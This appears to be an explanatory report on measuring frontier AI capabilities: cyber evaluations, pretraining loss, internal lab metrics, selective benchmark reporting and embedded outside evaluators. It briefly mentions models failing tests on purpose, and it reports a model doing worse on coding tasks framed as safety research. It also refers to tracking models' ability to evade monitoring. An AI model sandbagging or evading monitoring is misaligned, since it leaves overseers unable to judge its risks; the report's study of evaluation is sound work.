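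It also means that a model's failure has to be very convincing before anyone relies on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is not conclusive, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A model can also fail on purpose, but it can't fake taking over a network, so a success is harder to dispute.

Custom evaluations have drawbacks too. Zero Energy took months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI models, so nobody can use them to compare companies.

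### What the public evidence could settle

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and described the model as a leap in cyber skills. Sceptics thought the description was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, tried to settle the argument using only public evidence.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, including AISI's puzzles and first two ranges. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to build an attack from a known flaw, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill.

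The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used nearly saturated benchmarks rather than the newer, harder tests that showed the gap.

The evidence on finding unknown flaws was much less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. In May the count was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage. If organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching and found flaws at the same rate per dollar, the count would rise just as much without any improvement in the model.

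Results from curl, a heavily audited software library, also suggest caution. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several other AI tools, so Mythos Preview may have been no better than those tools at finding flaws, or there may have been few left to find. A fairer test would give the old and new models the same unexamined code and the same budget.

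The review also could not establish whether Mythos Preview could break into a defended company. AISI's ranges at the time had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI had written in April that it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems. Epoch AI's index showed hacking ability rising faster than before, but no score on it marks the point where a model can defeat a company's defences.

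## Measures kept inside AI companies

AI companies can measure things that outsiders can't, because they have unreleased models and training records. They seldom publish the results, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

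In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He published it because he wants companies to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety rules.

### How to calculate loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

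loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 90%, 60%, 50% and 25%, its loss is about 0.67. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity expresses the same result in another way:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2.01, and a loss of 0.60 gives 1.82. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI labels loss "log-perplexity" in its chart.

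Pachocki cares about loss because the better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress it, so a computer needs fewer bits to store it. At a loss of 0.70, a million tokens of code would take up about 126 kilobytes, and at 0.60 about 108. He thinks most other AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

### A test that only OpenAI can run

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. The code is private, so web crawlers gathering training data will not collect it. This makes contamination much less likely than on SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions were publicly available online. Some risk remains, because a model trained on OpenAI's other code could learn its programmers' habits.

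Loss also avoids several faults of the public coding tests. It involves no unclear task descriptions, unfair tests or choice of scaffold. It was still falling in late 2026, so it is not close to saturation. That satisfies one of the three conditions Bowman set out in 2023, but loss fails another because it is not comparable across companies.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because they would need both the code and the raw models, as they were before the training that turns them into products. They also can't judge whether the sample is typical. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

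### Did progress become seven times faster?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits OpenAI's figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The last column of the table applies each rate to the example above.

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Time to go from 0.70 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 4.5 years |
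| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 8 months |

The second rate is 7.1 times the first. The fit leaves out an unreleased model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from a Swedish news site, reports that METR's estimates of the ratio between the later and early rates ranged from four to ten, depending on how it fitted the trend. The early rate is so small that a slight error in it changes the ratio considerably. If loss had fallen by 0.032 a year before 2026, the later rate would be about five times as fast.

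One reason to suspect such an error is that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the new method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same code and the model predicts the code equally well, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.80 per token becomes 0.89. Without a correction, this change would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the acceleration. Measuring loss per character would solve the problem.

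The philosopher Toby Ord went further and suggested that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, some of the fast progress in 2026 belongs to the slow years before it. Averaged over the four years from late 2022, the fall in loss per year is

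(3.25 × 0.022 + 0.75 × 0.156) / 4 ≈ 0.047

which is about twice the early rate. gw presents this explanation as the one to beat, not as established fact.

Other measures also disagree. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that the measures may disagree because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Progress in using long reasoning can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two abilities. METR labels the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

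Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had already been falling steadily. OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its own pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up anywhere near sevenfold.

### What a fall in loss says about tasks

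As thezvi points out, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 25 points over a slightly shorter period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which accompanied the company's loss curve. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his figures. The AECI is a capability index that Anthropic uses.

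| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which reasons at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

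An average over tokens can also hide what matters for a task. Take an invented function of 100 tokens in which two tokens decide whether the program works. If the model's probability of choosing each of them correctly rises from 10% to 50%, its chance of getting both right rises from 1% to 25%. Its loss on the function falls by only

2 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) / 100 ≈ 0.032

A model could lower its loss by just as much by getting slightly better at guessing comments and variable names, and the program would still be as likely to fail.

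Loss is still informative. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka is fascinated by how well it still tracks the performance people notice in practice. But nobody has a table that converts loss into abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

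### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Loss has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because better methods let a company train a stronger model without using more computing power.

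oaoage summarises three objections from Kaplan. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The second objection applies to OpenAI's test, which contains only code. A company that put more code into its training data would probably get a lower loss on the test, even if the model became no better at anything else.

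In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. A cap would then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, particularly because a cap would give those companies strong reason to put more effort into the methods it doesn't limit.

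Kaplan would prefer to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Neither company is neutral, since each has proposed measures it already collects, but Kaplan's figures on reinforcement learning are hard to dismiss. A limit based on loss alone would have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

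### Paid comparisons and matched tasks

Other internal tests look more like ordinary use. In one that Bowman and Schiefer described at Anthropic in 2023, people are paid to compare replies. This suits a developer deciding which version of a model to release, because the people comparing can ask about anything and there is no answer key to leak.

Such a test needs many comparisons. If a new version wins 55 out of 100, the lead could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 550 wins out of 1,000, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the result shows only which version raters prefer, and they may prefer a confident reply to a correct one. A company could report a win for every new version for years without saying how well its models do a particular job.

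OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks without that framing.

### Where outsiders can't do the measuring

Public benchmarks cover an unreleased model only if its developer runs them and reports the results. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is a step ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time. Before any customer can try such a model, the company has to decide whether to continue training it and whether to let it work on the company's own systems.

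The automation of AI research is even harder to see from outside. A coding benchmark can show that a model is able to do a researcher's work, but not how much of the work the company has handed over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that only a company can collect:

- how much of its AI research AI itself performs
- how well the company oversees what its AI agents do
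- how it divides its computing power

Anthropic published a first set of these figures for itself. It expects them to change if companies agree to slow down.

Internal tests have advantages over public ones for measuring dangerous abilities. OpenAI had to decide how to protect GPT-6 Astra three months before the UK published its network tests, so it could not rely on them. It could also test the model without its safeguards, which outsiders can do only with the company's help. A detailed public test of how to attack a power station, for example, could help an attacker.

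Finally, a tester may need inside knowledge to get a model's best performance. For example, someone who tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 without knowing about OpenAI's memory features would have badly underestimated it. Outside evaluators already depend on what companies tell them, as METR did when it tested GPT-5. METR warned that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

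### No common scale and no outside check

Internal measures are poor evidence for comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the trends are comparable, and even those depend on the code each company picked. An outside body could keep a secret text and have every company test its models on it. But the companies would have to process the text on their own computers, as with FrontierMath's hidden questions, so it might not stay secret for long.

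Mistakes in internal benchmarks may also go uncorrected for longer. FrontierMath's errors took 19 months to correct, even with outside help, and outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test that only a company's staff can see.

The company also decides what to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance produces differences between their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the one where its model does best against the other, the reported lead will average about 5.6 points, which gives a false impression even if every published number is accurate.

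Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks AI companies choose to publicize. They recorded by hand every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones.

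| | Number | Share of the 231 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by only one developer | 146 | 63.2% |
| Highlighted for only one model | 89 | 38.5% |

The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME maths contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. If developers chose their benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include the 2025 AIME only about 22% of the time.

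Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it a test of coding and later a test of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. These errors did little to discourage mentions of the benchmark, more than 60% of which came after the report.

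Of the people who wrote the benchmarks, 43.9% worked in the AI industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had made itself.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight work mainly as "flexible narrative devices". Their data fit this view but don't prove it. A company with a new speech model needs speech tests that its rivals have no reason to run, so a benchmark that appears only once wasn't necessarily chosen to make the model look good. The researchers also had no record of the results companies left out, which would be direct evidence of selective reporting. And they excluded model cards, the longer documents in which companies often report more results, because they wanted to study what the general public sees. People who read only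 the announcements will still find models as hard to compare as the figures suggest.

### Evaluators with inside access

One partial remedy is to let outsiders see the internal evidence. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three above.

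In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each of the four organisations works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

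METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any information from the report that was not already public. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

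EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one of the published findings, that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase, but cited no decisive evidence. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

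METR kept the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they don't when a company publishes only its own account. They still have to trust METR's judgement, since they can't examine the evidence themselves.

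METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can mostly only advise and publish, so the timing of publication is important. If a company delays a worrying report until after it has released a model, customers and governments learn of the risk too late to influence the release.
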